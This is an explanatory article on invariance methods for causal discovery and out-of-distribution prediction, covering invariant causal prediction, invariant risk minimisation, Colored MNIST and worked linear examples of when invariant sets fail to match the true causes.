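# When invariance across environments fails to find causal features

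## What invariance methods assume and how they work

Invariance methods are used in statistics and machine learning to separate the causes of a quantity from variables that are only correlated with it. They require several datasets that measure the same variables under different conditions. A relationship that holds in every dataset may be causal, while one that changes between datasets is suspect. The best-known methods are invariant causal prediction (ICP), introduced in statistics in 2015, and invariant risk minimisation (IRM), introduced in 2019 for images and other raw inputs. Researchers have documented cases where such methods return features that are not causes, return nothing, or take too long to compute.

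*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduces the problem with a thought experiment about cows and camels. Suppose that most of the cows in a set of training photographs stand in green pastures and most of the camels stand in deserts. A neural network can get nearly every training picture right by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", but it will then fail on a cow standing on a beach. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, documented this kind of failure in real systems. A commercial image-recognition service recognized cows in alpine pastures but missed or mislabelled them on beaches. They also trained a classifier on wildlife photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the American Southwest. It got 19% of the pictures wrong at the sites that supplied its training data and 41% wrong at other sites,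 although the species and region were the same.

Green grass is a spurious feature here, because it correlates with the target but the correlation can change between environments. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), chooses the predictor with the lowest average error on all the training data pooled together. ERM does nothing to stop the predictor from relying on grass, partly because pooling hides differences between environments. Suppose that 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on grass and 90% of those photographed in another do. The difference is evidence that grass is unreliable, but it is lost when the two sets of photographs are combined.

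The cow example is a mild case. Arjovsky (2019) notes in the doctoral thesis *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* that the animal's shape always predicts the label correctly, while the grass does so only 80% or 90% of the time, so ERM with unlimited data would use the shape. The problem is harder when the spurious feature predicts the target better than the cause does in every training environment, and more data of the same kind doesn't help then.

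### Environments, mechanisms and causal parents

An environment is a dataset gathered under one set of conditions. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) gives two examples: data from ten countries, with each country as an environment, and economic data cut into blocks of consecutive dates. The same variables have different distributions in different environments. A distribution shift is a difference of this kind between the data a predictor was fitted to and the data it is used on. It is called covariate shift if only the distribution of the inputs changes (for example, more photographs come from beaches), and concept shift if the target's dependence on the inputs changes (for example, green is no longer associated with cows).

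This literature represents causation with the structural causal model, a list of equations, one for each variable. Each equation computes its variable from some of the others plus a random noise term, and the noise terms are independent of one another. The variables on the right-hand side of the equation for the target Y are its causal parents, or direct causes. An intervention replaces one or more of the equations, for example to hold a variable at zero or make it noisier. The theory treats environments as the results of interventions, mostly ones that nobody planned. *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (2026) describes differences between environments as changes that "mimic the effect" of an intervention nobody has performed.

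Invariance methods depend on one assumption, that no environment changes the equation for the target. The function that produces Y and the distribution of its noise stay the same whatever happens to the other variables. Patel (2026) calls this modularity in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, and an older name from economics is autonomy.

Under that assumption, the causal parents form an invariant set, meaning that Y has the same conditional distribution given those variables in every environment. If Y = f(parents, noise), then once the parents' values are fixed, the distribution of Y depends only on f and the noise, and neither varies with the environment. Interventions on the parents preserve this invariance because they change how often each combination of parent values occurs without changing how Y behaves given those values.

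Bühlmann recounts that the economist Trygve Haavelmo knew in 1943 that causes lead to invariance. Inferring causes from invariance is a much more recent idea. Invariance methods need this inference, but modularity alone does not justify it, because sets of variables other than the causal parents can also be invariant.

### An example with one cause and one effect

Arjovsky and colleagues use a model with three variables, in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂:

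X₁ = noise with variance σ²

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

All the noise is Gaussian with mean zero. There are two training environments, with σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. The task is to predict Y by linear regression on X₁, X₂ or both.

| Regression of Y on | Coefficients, σ² = 10 | Coefficients, σ² = 20 | Mean squared error in the two environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
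| X₂ | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.91 and 0.95 |

When Y is regressed on X₁ alone, the coefficient is 1, as in the equation for Y. When Y is regressed on X₂ alone, the coefficient is the covariance of X₂ and Y divided by the variance of X₂. The covariance equals the variance of Y, 2σ², and the variance of X₂ is 2σ² + 1, so the coefficient is 20/21 in one environment and 40/41 in the other. When Y is regressed on both variables, the coefficients are 1/(σ² + 1) for X₁ and σ²/(σ² + 1) for X₂. Only the regression on X₁ alone, the cause of Y, has the same coefficient in both environments.

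It is also by far the least accurate of the three. The effect X₂ is a nearly noiseless copy of Y, while predicting Y from the cause X₁ leaves an error of 10 or 20. ERM on equal amounts of data from the two environments therefore gives X₁ a coefficient of about 0.06 and X₂ a coefficient of about 0.94. This works well until an intervention changes X₂. If X₂ is set to a million, the ERM prediction is about 940,000, while Y stays within a few units of zero.

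### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the invariance of the causal parents into a statistical procedure. ICP has two steps:

1. For every set S of candidate variables, including the empty set, test the hypothesis that Y depends on S in the same way in all environments, at a significance level α such as 0.05.
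2. Return the intersection of all the sets that the test did not reject, that is, the variables that belong to every one of them.

For linear models, one of the tests Peters and colleagues propose fits a single regression to the pooled data and checks whether the residuals (the differences between the actual and predicted values of Y) have the same mean and variance in each environment.

A variant of the three-variable example shows why the method takes an intersection. In this variant, the noise in Y has variance 10 in both environments, and only the variance of X₁ changes, from 10 to 20. The empty set fails the test because the variance of Y rises from 20 to 30, and {X₂} fails because its coefficient moves from 0.952 to 0.968. {X₁} passes, and so does {X₁, X₂}, whose coefficients stay at 0.091 and 0.909 because they depend only on the noise in Y and X₂, which does not change. The intersection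 of the two sets that pass is {X₁}, the true cause.

With little data, the test may well miss the difference between 0.952 and 0.968. Then {X₂} survives too, the intersection of the surviving sets is empty, and ICP returns no causes. ICP is designed to err by omitting causes rather than by returning false ones. It guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, every variable it returns is a causal parent. The proof relies only on the test of the true set of parents. If that test does not reject, the true set is among those being intersected, so the intersection contains only parents. A valid test rejects the true set with probability at most α. ICP is not guaranteed to find all the parents, or any. With a single environment, for example, nothing can vary across environments, so the empty set passes and the output is empty.

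The guarantee does not cover the original version of the example, in which σ² changes everywhere, because the noise in Y's own equation then differs between the environments, which violates modularity. Given X₁, the variance of Y is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so with enough data ICP rejects even the true cause. Arjovsky and colleagues reasonably criticize ICP for this, since real measurements are often noisier in some places than in others and the best prediction from X₁ is the same regardless of the noise level.

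### Invariant risk minimisation

ICP also needs someone to hand it a list of meaningful variables. A photograph comes as pixels, and no fixed subset of pixels is "the cow", because the cow can stand anywhere in the frame. IRM therefore looks for features to compute from the input. It splits the model into a featuriser Φ, which turns the raw input into features, and a final predictor w, which turns the features into a prediction. Write Rᵉ for the average loss in environment e. The IRM problem is then:

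choose Φ and w to minimise the sum of Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over the training environments,

subject to w being, in every training environment e, a predictor with the lowest possible Rᵉ on top of Φ.

If the same w is optimal on top of Φ in every environment, then w∘Φ is an invariant predictor. For squared error and the usual classification loss, this means that the average of Y given the features is the same in every environment. This condition is weaker than ICP's, which requires the whole conditional distribution to be the same. That is why IRM can accept X₁ in the example with changing noise, where the average of Y given X₁ is X₁ whatever σ² is.

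Checking the constraint for any candidate Φ requires solving a separate minimisation in each environment, which is impractical while training a neural network. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with a penalty based on the slope of the loss with respect to w, which is zero when w is optimal and varies smoothly around that point. Penalising the distance between w and the best predictor for each environment works less well. Suppose the features are X₁ and c·X₂, and training can remove X₂ by shrinking c to zero. The regression coefficient on c·X₂ is 0.909/c, which grows without limit as c shrinks and drops to zero only when c is exactly zero, so the distance penalty is most extreme right next to the correct answer.

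There is one more loophole to close. Training could shrink the features and enlarge w to match, which would leave every prediction as it was while driving the penalty towards zero. The remedy is to fix w at the number 1 and let Φ produce the whole prediction. The result is IRMv1, the version that people actually run:

minimise over Φ the sum, over training environments, of Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)²

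The penalty weight λ sets the importance of invariance relative to training loss. The penalty uses the dummy multiplier w, which leaves the predictions unchanged, to measure whether scaling them all up or down would reduce the loss in some environment. If it would, the predictor is not optimal in that environment.

In the three-variable example, the predictor Φ = X₁ has zero penalty in both environments and a total loss of 30. The predictor Φ = 0.952·X₂, which is the best use of X₂ when σ² = 10, has a total loss of only about 1.95. However, scaling it up would reduce the loss when σ² = 20, and the squared slope there gives it a penalty of 3.29. IRMv1 therefore scores X₁ better than this predictor only if λ is above roughly 8.5. Among all linear combinations of X₁ and X₂, only X₁ itself and the predictor that is always zero have zero penalty in both environments. The zero predictor has a total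 loss of 60, so X₁ scores better. With a large enough λ, the IRMv1 solution is therefore very close to X₁, the causal predictor.

This favourable result depends heavily on the example. Even in linear models, IRM needs enough environments relative to the number of spurious features. The IRMv1 penalty is also a looser condition than IRM's constraint, and this difference matters for coloured digits.

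*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger et al., 2020) introduces another penalty, REx, on the variance of the losses across environments, so a predictor scores badly if it does much better in one environment than in another. Changing noise is a difficulty for REx, as it is for ICP. In the example above, X₁ has losses of 10 and 20, so REx penalises it.

### Colored MNIST

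Most later work on IRM refers back to one experiment, Colored MNIST. Arjovsky and colleagues built it from MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, so that colour would predict the label better than shape in training but would usually mislead in testing. They first labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1. They then flipped a random 25% of the labels, so shape can predict the final label at most 75% of the time. Finally, they coloured images with final label 1 red and those with final label 0 green, but swapped the colours in 20% of cases in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

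A red digit therefore has label 1 about 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, so no single estimate is right for both. The digit's shape predicts the label with 75% accuracy in every environment. Unlike the cow's shape, it is a worse predictor than the spurious feature in both training environments, so ERM would fail even with unlimited data. The experiment used small networks, and the accuracies are averages over ten runs.

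| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM, trained with IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75% | 75% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

As expected, ERM relies mostly on colour. Its training accuracy is slightly above the 85% that colour allows on average, so the network must also have memorised some of the randomly flipped labels. IRM's accuracy is about 17 points lower than ERM's in training but about 50 points higher at test, six points below that of a network trained without colour. IRM's test accuracy also varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points against 0.6 for ERM. Krueger and colleagues later replaced the IRMv1 penalty with the REx penalty, kept the other settings, and got 68.7% at test.

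These striking results help explain why the method attracted attention, but the experiment's conditions were about as favourable as possible. There was only one spurious feature, the environments differed sharply, and the test environment reversed the colours.

### Causes, invariant predictors and good predictions

Writers on this subject often conflate three goals: finding the causes of Y, finding an invariant predictor, and predicting well in new environments. Arjovsky proves that the three coincide under a generous condition, when the new environments include every possible intervention that leaves the mechanism for Y unchanged. The three-variable example shows why. If X₂ can take any value, every linear predictor that gives it any weight has unlimited worst-case error, so only the prediction from X₁ is safe. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023) cites a version of this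 result by Nicolai Meinshausen for linear models, in which the causal predictor is the only one that minimizes worst-case error when interventions of any strength can be made on every variable except Y.

Without some of those interventions, the goals require different variables. In the earlier variant, where only the variance of X₁ changes, the regression on X₁ and X₂ together is invariant even though X₂ is an effect of Y. Its error is 0.91, against 10 for the regression on the cause. If future environments will also differ only in X₁, a forecaster should use both variables. Someone who wants to raise Y should not try to do it through X₂, because raising X₂ does not affect Y. Krueger and colleagues likewise explain that REx is for prediction in new environments and not for causal inference, because an invariant predictor can use relationships that aren't causal, but choosing an intervention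 requires a causal model.

An invariant predictor need not be the most accurate one. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) define the "optimal invariant predictor" as the one that makes the best use of all the invariant features and ignores the rest. They note that a predictor that also uses the changeable features will be more accurate wherever those features are informative. In the original example, a new environment with σ² = 15 would look much like the training data. The ERM regression would have an error of about 0.94 there, and the regression on X₁ would have an error of 15. Invariance helps when the new environment is different enough to break the spurious correlation. Whether it will be is a judgement about the world, because training data can't settle the question.

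The word "cause" is rather loose when applied to images. In the thesis, Arjovsky asks what a causal graph between pixels would be, and says that causality and invariance are tools for the aim of predicting in new environments. In the model that Rosenfeld and colleagues analyse, the label produces the invariant features, but they remark that one could just as well view the causation as running the other way. Even a method that recovered those features perfectly would therefore not settle the direction of causation.

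What counts as a failure depends on whether the goal is to find causes or to predict. When ICP returns the empty set, its output includes no false causes and its guarantee holds, but anyone who needed a predictor is left with only the average of Y. A network can predict well in a new environment using a feature that is not a cause, provided that the feature's relation to the target happens to stay the same.

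## Sets of variables that are invariant but are not the causes

Small samples and imperfect tests cause many of the problems with invariance methods, but not all of them. Suppose the data are unlimited and include every variable that matters, and no environment changes the equation for the target Y. The causal parents of Y then form an invariant set. (If a parent were missing from the data, the observed parents need not be invariant.) Other sets are usually invariant too, so a method needs a rule for choosing among them.

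### Adding variables to the causes

Adding non-descendants of Y to the full set of its parents never destroys invariance. Non-descendants are the other variables that Y does not affect, directly or indirectly. Suppose that rainfall affects crop yield only by making the soil moister. Among fields with equally moist soil, rainfall then gives no further information about yield, so the distribution of yield given moisture and rainfall is the same as its distribution given moisture alone. Since {moisture} is invariant, {moisture, rainfall} is too, even though rainfall is not a direct cause of yield.

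The general argument is the same. With the parents' values fixed, Y varies only through the noise in its own equation, and that noise is independent of every non-descendant. This is the local Markov property, and Patel uses it to prove that invariance cannot identify the parents. If there are ten other non-descendants, adding any subset of them to the parents gives an invariant set, so there are at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such sets.

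These extra variables do not harm prediction when data are unlimited, because the best predictor from moisture and rainfall gives rainfall no weight. They are a problem for someone who wants a list of causes, since a set can pass the test even if some of its members are not causes.

### When every invariant set contains the causes

Patel also proves that, under two conditions on the environments, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain every parent of Y and no descendant of Y:

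- Descendant activation: for any set that contains a descendant of Y, the distribution of Y given that set differs between at least two environments.
- Parent activation: the same is true for any set that lacks at least one parent.

The proof is short because most of it follows directly from the conditions. The first condition rules out every set that contains a descendant, and the second rules out every set that omits a parent. The remaining sets, which consist of the parents plus non-descendants, are always invariant. Patel acknowledges that the conditions stipulate what the environments must reveal, without deriving it from weaker assumptions. The theorem is still useful for diagnosis because each condition can fail while the other holds.

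Parent activation alone guarantees that every invariant set contains all the parents. Since the parents are themselves an invariant set, they are the smallest one and also the intersection of all invariant sets, which is what ICP returns. Descendant activation matters for a method like IRM, which looks for the most accurate invariant predictor.

### Two kinds of weak environment

A model with one cause and one effect is enough to break each condition in turn:

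Y = X₁ + noise with variance 1

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

All the variables are Gaussian with mean zero, and X₁ has variance 1 in the first environment. In the second environment, the variance of X₁, the variance of the noise in X₂, or both can rise to 4.

| Set | Only X₁ changes | Only the noise in X₂ changes | Both change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty set | Not invariant | Invariant | Not invariant |
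| {X₁} | Invariant | Invariant | Invariant |
| {X₂} | Not invariant | Not invariant | Not invariant |
| {X₁, X₂} | Invariant | Not invariant | Not invariant |
| **ICP returns** | {X₁} | Nothing | {X₁} |
| **Most accurate invariant predictor** | (X₁ + X₂)/2 | X₁ | X₁ |

If only X₁ changes, descendant activation fails, because the relationship between Y and its effect X₂ stays the same. X₁ and X₂ each differ from Y by independent noise with variance 1, so the best prediction of Y from both is their average. Neither noise distribution changes, so the average is the best prediction in both environments. Its error variance is 0.5, compared with 1 for the causal predictor X₁.

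IRM minimises training error among invariant predictors, so it returns the average. ERM returns it too, since no linear predictor has lower error in either environment. The invariance constraint has no effect here, and a larger penalty weight would not help because the average has zero penalty.

Now suppose that the predictor meets a new environment where X₂ = −Y + noise with variance 1, while X₁ has variance 4. The average misses Y by

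X₁ + 1.5 × (noise in Y) − 0.5 × (noise in X₂),

which has variance 4 + 2.25 + 0.25 = 6.5. The causal predictor still has an error variance of 1. Even predicting zero every time would be better than the average, with an error variance of 5.

ICP correctly returns X₁ in this case, because X₁ is the only variable in both {X₁} and {X₁, X₂}. It does worse if only the noise in X₂ changes, because parent activation then fails. Y has the same distribution in both environments, so the empty set is invariant and ICP selects no variables. The only prediction left is the average of Y, with an error variance of 2. The most accurate invariant predictor is now the causal one, because the best weight on X₂ differs between environments and IRM has to drop X₂.

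The two selection rules therefore fail when the environments vary too little, but in different ways. Choosing the most accurate invariant predictor can include an effect whose link to Y never changed, while taking the intersection can drop a cause that never changed. Someone who knew which kind of change the environments contained could choose the right rule, but they would then already know a good deal about which variables are causes.

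ICP is justified in returning nothing when only the noise in X₂ changes, because the data then look exactly as they would if X₁ were an effect of Y, with Y having variance 2 and X₁ = Y/2 + noise with variance 0.5. No method can distinguish these two models using the distributions alone. If only X₁ changes, the data also fit a model in which X₂ is a second cause, with X₂ = X₁ + noise with variance 2 and Y = (X₁ + X₂)/2 + noise with variance 0.5. X₁ is a parent of Y in both this model and the true one, and ICP returns only X₁. IRM's choice amounts to a guess between models that fit equally well, and the guess happens to be right in one column of the table and wrong in another.

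The same ambiguity appears in a method that does not test sets. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) studies an estimator that takes the difference between a linear predictor's squared errors in two environments and finds the weights at which the slope of that difference is zero. Let b₁ and b₂ be the weights on X₁ and X₂. If only X₁ changes, the solutions are all the pairs with b₁ + b₂ = 1. If only the noise in X₂ changes, b₂ must be 0 but b₁ can be anything. If both change, the only solution is the causal one, b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0. More generally, Berarducci and colleagues show that the solution is unique if the two environments differ enough in every direction of the input variables.

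### Which causes ICP can find

Peters and colleagues give several conditions under which ICP would return every parent of Y in a linear Gaussian model, given unlimited data. One is a separate intervention on each variable other than Y, either fixing the variable at a value other than its usual mean or changing the mean or variance of its noise. Another is a single extra environment in which the noise in every variable except Y is scaled or shifted by its own random amount. Intervening on just one parent can also be enough if all the other parents directly cause it and the model's coefficients don't take special values that cancel out.

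ICP can fail to find any causes, even when an experimenter intervenes on all of them, if their effects cancel. In an example from Peters and colleagues, Y = A + B + noise and B = −A + noise, and A has the same distribution as the noise in B. The two A terms cancel, so Y equals the noise in B plus its own noise. Setting A to zero leaves Y unchanged. Setting B to zero makes Y equal to A plus its own noise, which has the same distribution as before. Y therefore has the same distribution with no intervention and under either intervention, so the empty set is invariant and ICP returns no causes. If the experimenter had set B to 1 instead, the mean of Y would have changed and the empty set would not have been invariant. Such exact cancellations are unlikely to arise by chance.

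Mogensen, Thams and Peters (2022), in *Invariant Ancestry Search*, worked out exactly which parents ICP returns when there are no cancellations or hidden variables. It returns a parent of Y in two cases:

1. The environments act directly on that parent.
2. The parent directly causes some other direct or indirect cause of Y on which the environments act.

For an example of the second case, suppose that temperature and soil moisture both affect crop yield, that temperature also affects soil moisture, and that the environments are farms with different irrigation. How well moisture predicts temperature then depends on the irrigation, so the distribution of yield given moisture alone changes from farm to farm. Only a set that includes both variables can be invariant. ICP therefore returns both causes, although irrigation acts only on moisture.

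ICP misses all other parents, including some whose distributions change a lot. In the simpler model, rainfall affects yield only through moisture. If the environments differ only in rainfall, moisture also varies between them. But {rainfall} is invariant, because the mechanisms after rainfall in the chain are unchanged, and {moisture} is invariant too. The two sets have no variable in common, so ICP returns nothing.

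This case also qualifies Patel's account of parent activation. Patel suggests that it is enough for some environment to shift each parent's distribution given the other parents, as long as the shift does not cancel out. Moisture is the only parent here and its distribution does shift, yet {rainfall} still passes the invariance test without moisture. The condition about cancellation must therefore also rule out changes that reach a parent entirely through its own causes, which are common.

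Researchers have proposed two ways to get more out of the invariant sets. In the first, Mogensen and colleagues take every invariant set that would stop being invariant if it lost any one member, and return the union of these sets instead of an intersection. In the rainfall example, the union contains both rainfall and moisture. With unlimited data, every variable in the union is a direct or indirect cause of Y. This is a weaker claim than ICP makes, but it is enough for finding out what might influence Y.

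The union is riskier with real data, because it can include an effect of the target if the test fails to reject a set containing one. Mogensen and colleagues tried it on measurements of 6,170 yeast genes, from 160 ordinary samples and 1,479 samples with one gene deleted. They counted a predicted cause as correct if deleting it pushed the target gene's activity into the most extreme 1% at either end of its usual range. Their method predicted 23 cause-and-effect pairs, of which 7 were correct. ICP had predicted 8 pairs on the same data, of which 6 were correct. The new method found one more correct pair but also 14 more wrong ones, which supports ICP's more conservative approach.

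*Efficient Identification of Direct Causal Parents* takes another approach, which combines invariance with accuracy.

The algorithm in *Efficient Identification of Direct Causal Parents via Invariance and Minimum Error Testing* (2024) goes through the sets from smallest to largest and discards any invariant set that contains a smaller invariant set. This removes sets like {X₁, X₂}, which include an effect along with the causes. It then uses prediction error to find the parents among the remaining sets. In the rainfall example, moisture predicts yield better than rainfall does, so the algorithm can pick out moisture. It finds all the parents if all the test results are correct and the environments affect every parent, directly or indirectly. A single intervention far upstream can be enough to affect them all.

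Neither proposal helps if the environments do not affect Y at all, because the empty set is then the smallest invariant set. This may be common in practice. In the yeast data, the empty set passed the invariance test for 3,631 of the 6,170 genes, although Mogensen and colleagues had deliberately made the empty set hard to reject.

### Patel's experiments

Patel checked the theory on simulated data with eight variables, including three parents and three direct effects of Y, in five environments that satisfied both conditions. With 1,000 observations, the test accepted the parents in all eight random models, as the theory predicted. It also rejected every set made up of only some of the parents, rejected every effect on its own, and accepted every set made up of the parents and one non-descendant. With 2,000 observations, it accepted 92% of the sets of that last kind, a difference too small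 to mean much with eight models. However, the test wrongly accepted at least one set of fewer than three variables in two of the eight models with 1,000 observations, and in one with 2,000.

A second experiment, with 1,000 variables, four parents and 2,000 observations, weakened parent activation. The scores below are the number of variables in both the returned set and the true set of parents, divided by the number in either, so 1 is perfect. The last column gives scores for a preliminary step that picks four variables by their association with Y, without testing invariance.

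| Changes to the parents | Intersection of invariant sets | Smallest invariant set | Association only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every parent, in every new environment | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Each parent in one environment | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| None | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

The association score hardly changed, so the parents were still about as easy to detect as predictors, but the evidence from invariance disappeared. As parent activation weakened, the intersection shrank towards the empty set and contained at most 0.12 false causes per run on average.

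Parent activation can fail even when the environments change every parent. Patel demonstrates this with a saturating mechanism, one whose output levels off or stays bounded however large its input. The function is tanh z + ½ sin 2z, where z is a weighted sum of the parents, and its value stays between −1.5 and 1.5. A large shift in one parent can move z to a range where shifts in the other parents no longer visibly change Y.

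A simpler function shows how this hides a parent. Let Y = tanh(A + B) + noise, where A and B are independent with variance 1. Both have mean 0 in the first environment, while in the second A has mean 10 and B has mean 3. When A is near 10, tanh(A + B) is almost exactly 1 regardless of B. B does affect Y when A is near 0, but such values of A occur only in the first environment, so they cannot be compared across environments. The set {A} therefore looks invariant, and ICP leaves out B. The intervention on B was substantial, but the one on A concealed its effect. So stronger interventions are not always more informative, and nobody can check for this problem from the data without already knowing the function.

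### Changes in the target's own noise

ICP rejects even the true parents if the variance of the noise in Y differs between environments, and the other sets can fail too. In the model with one cause and one effect, suppose that variance rises from 1 to 4 and nothing else changes. The variance of Y then rises from 2 to 5, the best weight on X₂ alone rises from 2/3 to 5/6, and its weight alongside X₁ rises from 1/2 to 4/5. No set is invariant, so ICP returns nothing.

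When every set fails, the analyst can at least tell this apart from the case where ICP returns nothing because the empty set passed. If only a small number of environments, at most V, change the equation for Y, Peters and colleagues suggest accepting any set that is invariant across some group containing all but V of the environments. This doesn't help with two environments, because leaving one out leaves nothing to compare.

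IRM avoids the problem because its condition concerns only the average of Y. Arjovsky and colleagues compared IRM with ICP in eight simulated set-ups and found that ICP rejected most variables as causes, so its errors were large on the causal weights and small on the others. But the comparison put ICP at a disadvantage, because ICP needs constant noise in Y, no hidden common causes and unmixed variables, and only one of the eight set-ups met all three conditions.

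More non-causal predictors satisfy IRM's weaker requirement. Suppose that the variance of X₁ rises from 1 to 1.5 and the variance of the noise in X₂ from 1 to 1.25. The best weight on X₂ alone is 2/3 in both environments, so it satisfies IRM's condition. Its error variances are 0.67 and 0.83, lower than the 1 that X₁ achieves, so IRM would select the effect X₂ and ignore the cause X₁. ICP would reject {X₂} because the error variance changes. The example requires the variances of Y and of the noise in X₂ to grow by the same proportion, a coincidence that probably wouldn't hold in a third environment.

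The estimator that Berarducci and colleagues study can select a variable that is not a cause of Y, which is worse than returning nothing. If X₁ and the noise in Y both change in variance but the noise in X₂ does not, the estimator's only solution gives X₂ a weight of 1 and X₁ a weight of 0. This case violates their stated condition that the average product of each input with the error of the causal predictor must be the same in both environments.

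Changes in the target's noise are an obstacle for some methods, but Montagna (2025) proves in *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* that they can help to identify the whole causal graph, even with nonlinear equations. The proof requires a base environment and two others that rescale the noise in every variable, including the target, by sufficiently different amounts. The functions must stay the same across environments, the noise must be Gaussian, and there can be no hidden common causes. The result requires much richer variation between environments than ICP does, and stronger assumptions about the noise.

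### Badly chosen environments

Often the analyst has a single dataset that is not divided into environments. Splitting it at random does not help, because both halves have the same distribution. Every set of variables is then invariant, so ICP returns the empty set and IRM reduces to ERM. Shuffling data from different sources causes a similar problem. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the digits behind MNIST came from different writers under different conditions, and that the people who prepared the dataset mixed the writers together. This discarded the information about what stays stable from one writer to another.

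Splitting the data on an effect of the target can make ICP return that effect as a cause. Suppose we split a single environment of the model above, with all variances at their original values, into cases with positive X₂ and the rest. Among cases with X₁ = 0, the average of Y is about 0.56 in the first group and −0.56 in the second, because a high X₂ is a sign of a high Y. The true cause {X₁} therefore fails the test, and so does the empty set. But {X₂} passes because X₂ determines the group, so the group adds no information about Y once X₂ is known. {X₁, X₂} passes for the same reason. The intersection of the passing sets is {X₂}, so ICP returns an effect as the only cause, and more data would make this result more certain.

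ICP's guarantee requires the true parents to be invariant, so it does not cover this split. Peters and colleagues preserve the guarantee by splitting only on a variable known not to be a descendant of Y, for example because it precedes Y in time. Merging environments is also safe, but it can only reduce the number of causes that ICP could find with unlimited data.

They applied the rule to records of 4,739 American school pupils to look for causes of earning a bachelor's degree. They split the pupils into those living more than 10 miles from a four-year college and those living closer, a distance settled before any pupil could earn a degree. Of the 8,192 possible sets of variables, 1,565 passed the test. The empty set failed because the two groups earned degrees at different rates. Only the pupil's test score and having a father without a degree had effects whose 90% confidence intervals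 excluded zero.

The analysis also assumes that distance has no direct effect on earning a degree, which is debatable, since a nearby college is cheaper to attend. Peters and colleagues argue that violating this kind of assumption usually reduces the method's power and does not produce false causes. Many sets passed, but this is only weak evidence that the assumption holds, because a test with little power would also have accepted many sets.

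## A linear model with too few environments

IRM can fail when there are too few environments, even if every spurious feature changes across them. IRM builds its own features from the raw input, so it can combine several features that change into one that does not. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that, in a simple classification model, the number of environments needed to rule this out grows linearly with the number of spurious features.

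### The model and the threshold

The label Y is 1 or −1, with the same probabilities in every environment. Given the label, the features are independent Gaussians. An invariant feature has mean m when Y = 1 and −m when Y = −1, and neither m nor the variance depends on the environment. The dₑ spurious features follow the same pattern, except that their means and shared variance differ between environments.

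The learner observes only linear mixtures of these features, much as several microphones in a room each record a mixture of the voices. The mixing loses no information. The learner also has unlimited data from each environment, so sampling error cannot explain any failure.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove two results for IRM with a linear featuriser:

- With more than dₑ environments, and under conditions on the means and variances that they consider mild, every featuriser that satisfies IRM's constraint with a non-zero final predictor ignores the spurious features.
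- With dₑ environments or fewer, some featuriser satisfies the constraint, uses spurious features and has a lower training loss than the best predictor based on invariant features alone. This requires linearly independent means, so that no environment's list of spurious means is a weighted sum of the other lists.

IRM picks the feasible predictor with the lowest training loss, so its exact solution in the second case relies on spurious features. More data or a better optimiser would not change that.

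### Two environments and two spurious features

A small example shows how this happens. Suppose that when Y = 1, an invariant feature C has mean 1, and spurious features S₁ and S₂ have means (2, 1) in the first environment and (1, 2) in the second. When Y = −1, the means change sign. All variances are 1, and the two labels are equally common.

If a feature has mean m and variance v, the log-odds that Y = 1 are 2m/v times its value, so its best weight is 2m/v. For S₁ alone, the best weight is 4 in the first environment and 2 in the second. For S₂ alone, it is 2 in the first and 4 in the second, so neither feature satisfies IRM's constraint on its own.

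Their sum has the same mean in both environments. Dividing it by √2 keeps the variance at 1 and makes the mean 3/√2, or about 2.12, so the best weight on (S₁ + S₂)/√2 is 4.24 in both environments. Nothing in the training data shows that this combination is spurious, and it predicts the label much better than C does.

| Features used | Accuracy in both training environments | Accuracy in a new environment with means (−2, −1) |
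|---|---|---|
| C | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| (S₁ + S₂)/√2 | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| Both | 99.0% | 6.8% |

IRM returns the predictor in the last row, which outputs 1 whenever 2C + 3S₁ + 3S₂ is positive. ERM returns the same predictor. The two environments are identical except that S₁ and S₂ swap roles, so training on the pooled data gives them equal weights. The IRM constraint excludes some predictors, such as 2C + 4S₁ + 2S₂, which is the best rule for the first environment and 99.3% accurate there, but ERM would not have chosen that rule either.

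The new environment in the table is a harsh test because it reverses both spurious means of the first environment. A new environment with means (3, 0) would leave the sum of S₁ and S₂ unchanged. IRM's predictor would still be 99.0% accurate there, and a predictor using C alone would be 15 points less accurate. IRM's predictor fails when a new environment varies in a direction in which the training environments did not.

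The failure also depends on IRM's freedom to combine variables. Suppose that C, S₁ and S₂ came as separate variables and a method could only keep or drop each one. Only {C} and the empty set would pass the invariance test, because the best weights for any set containing S₁ or S₂ change across environments. ICP would return no variables, but a method that chose the most accurate invariant set would correctly choose C. Methods can't select variables this way when the inputs are mixtures of them, like pixels.

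### What a third environment adds

If we add a third training environment with means (1, −1), the sum of S₁ and S₂ has mean zero there, so it carries no information about the label and its best weight is 0 instead of 4.24. No other combination of the two can replace it, because a combination has the same mean in the first two environments only if it weights S₁ and S₂ equally, which gives it mean zero in the third. Mixing in C does not help, because C adds the same amount to the mean in every environment. IRM therefore has to drop both spurious features and return C, while ERM would still use the spurious features.

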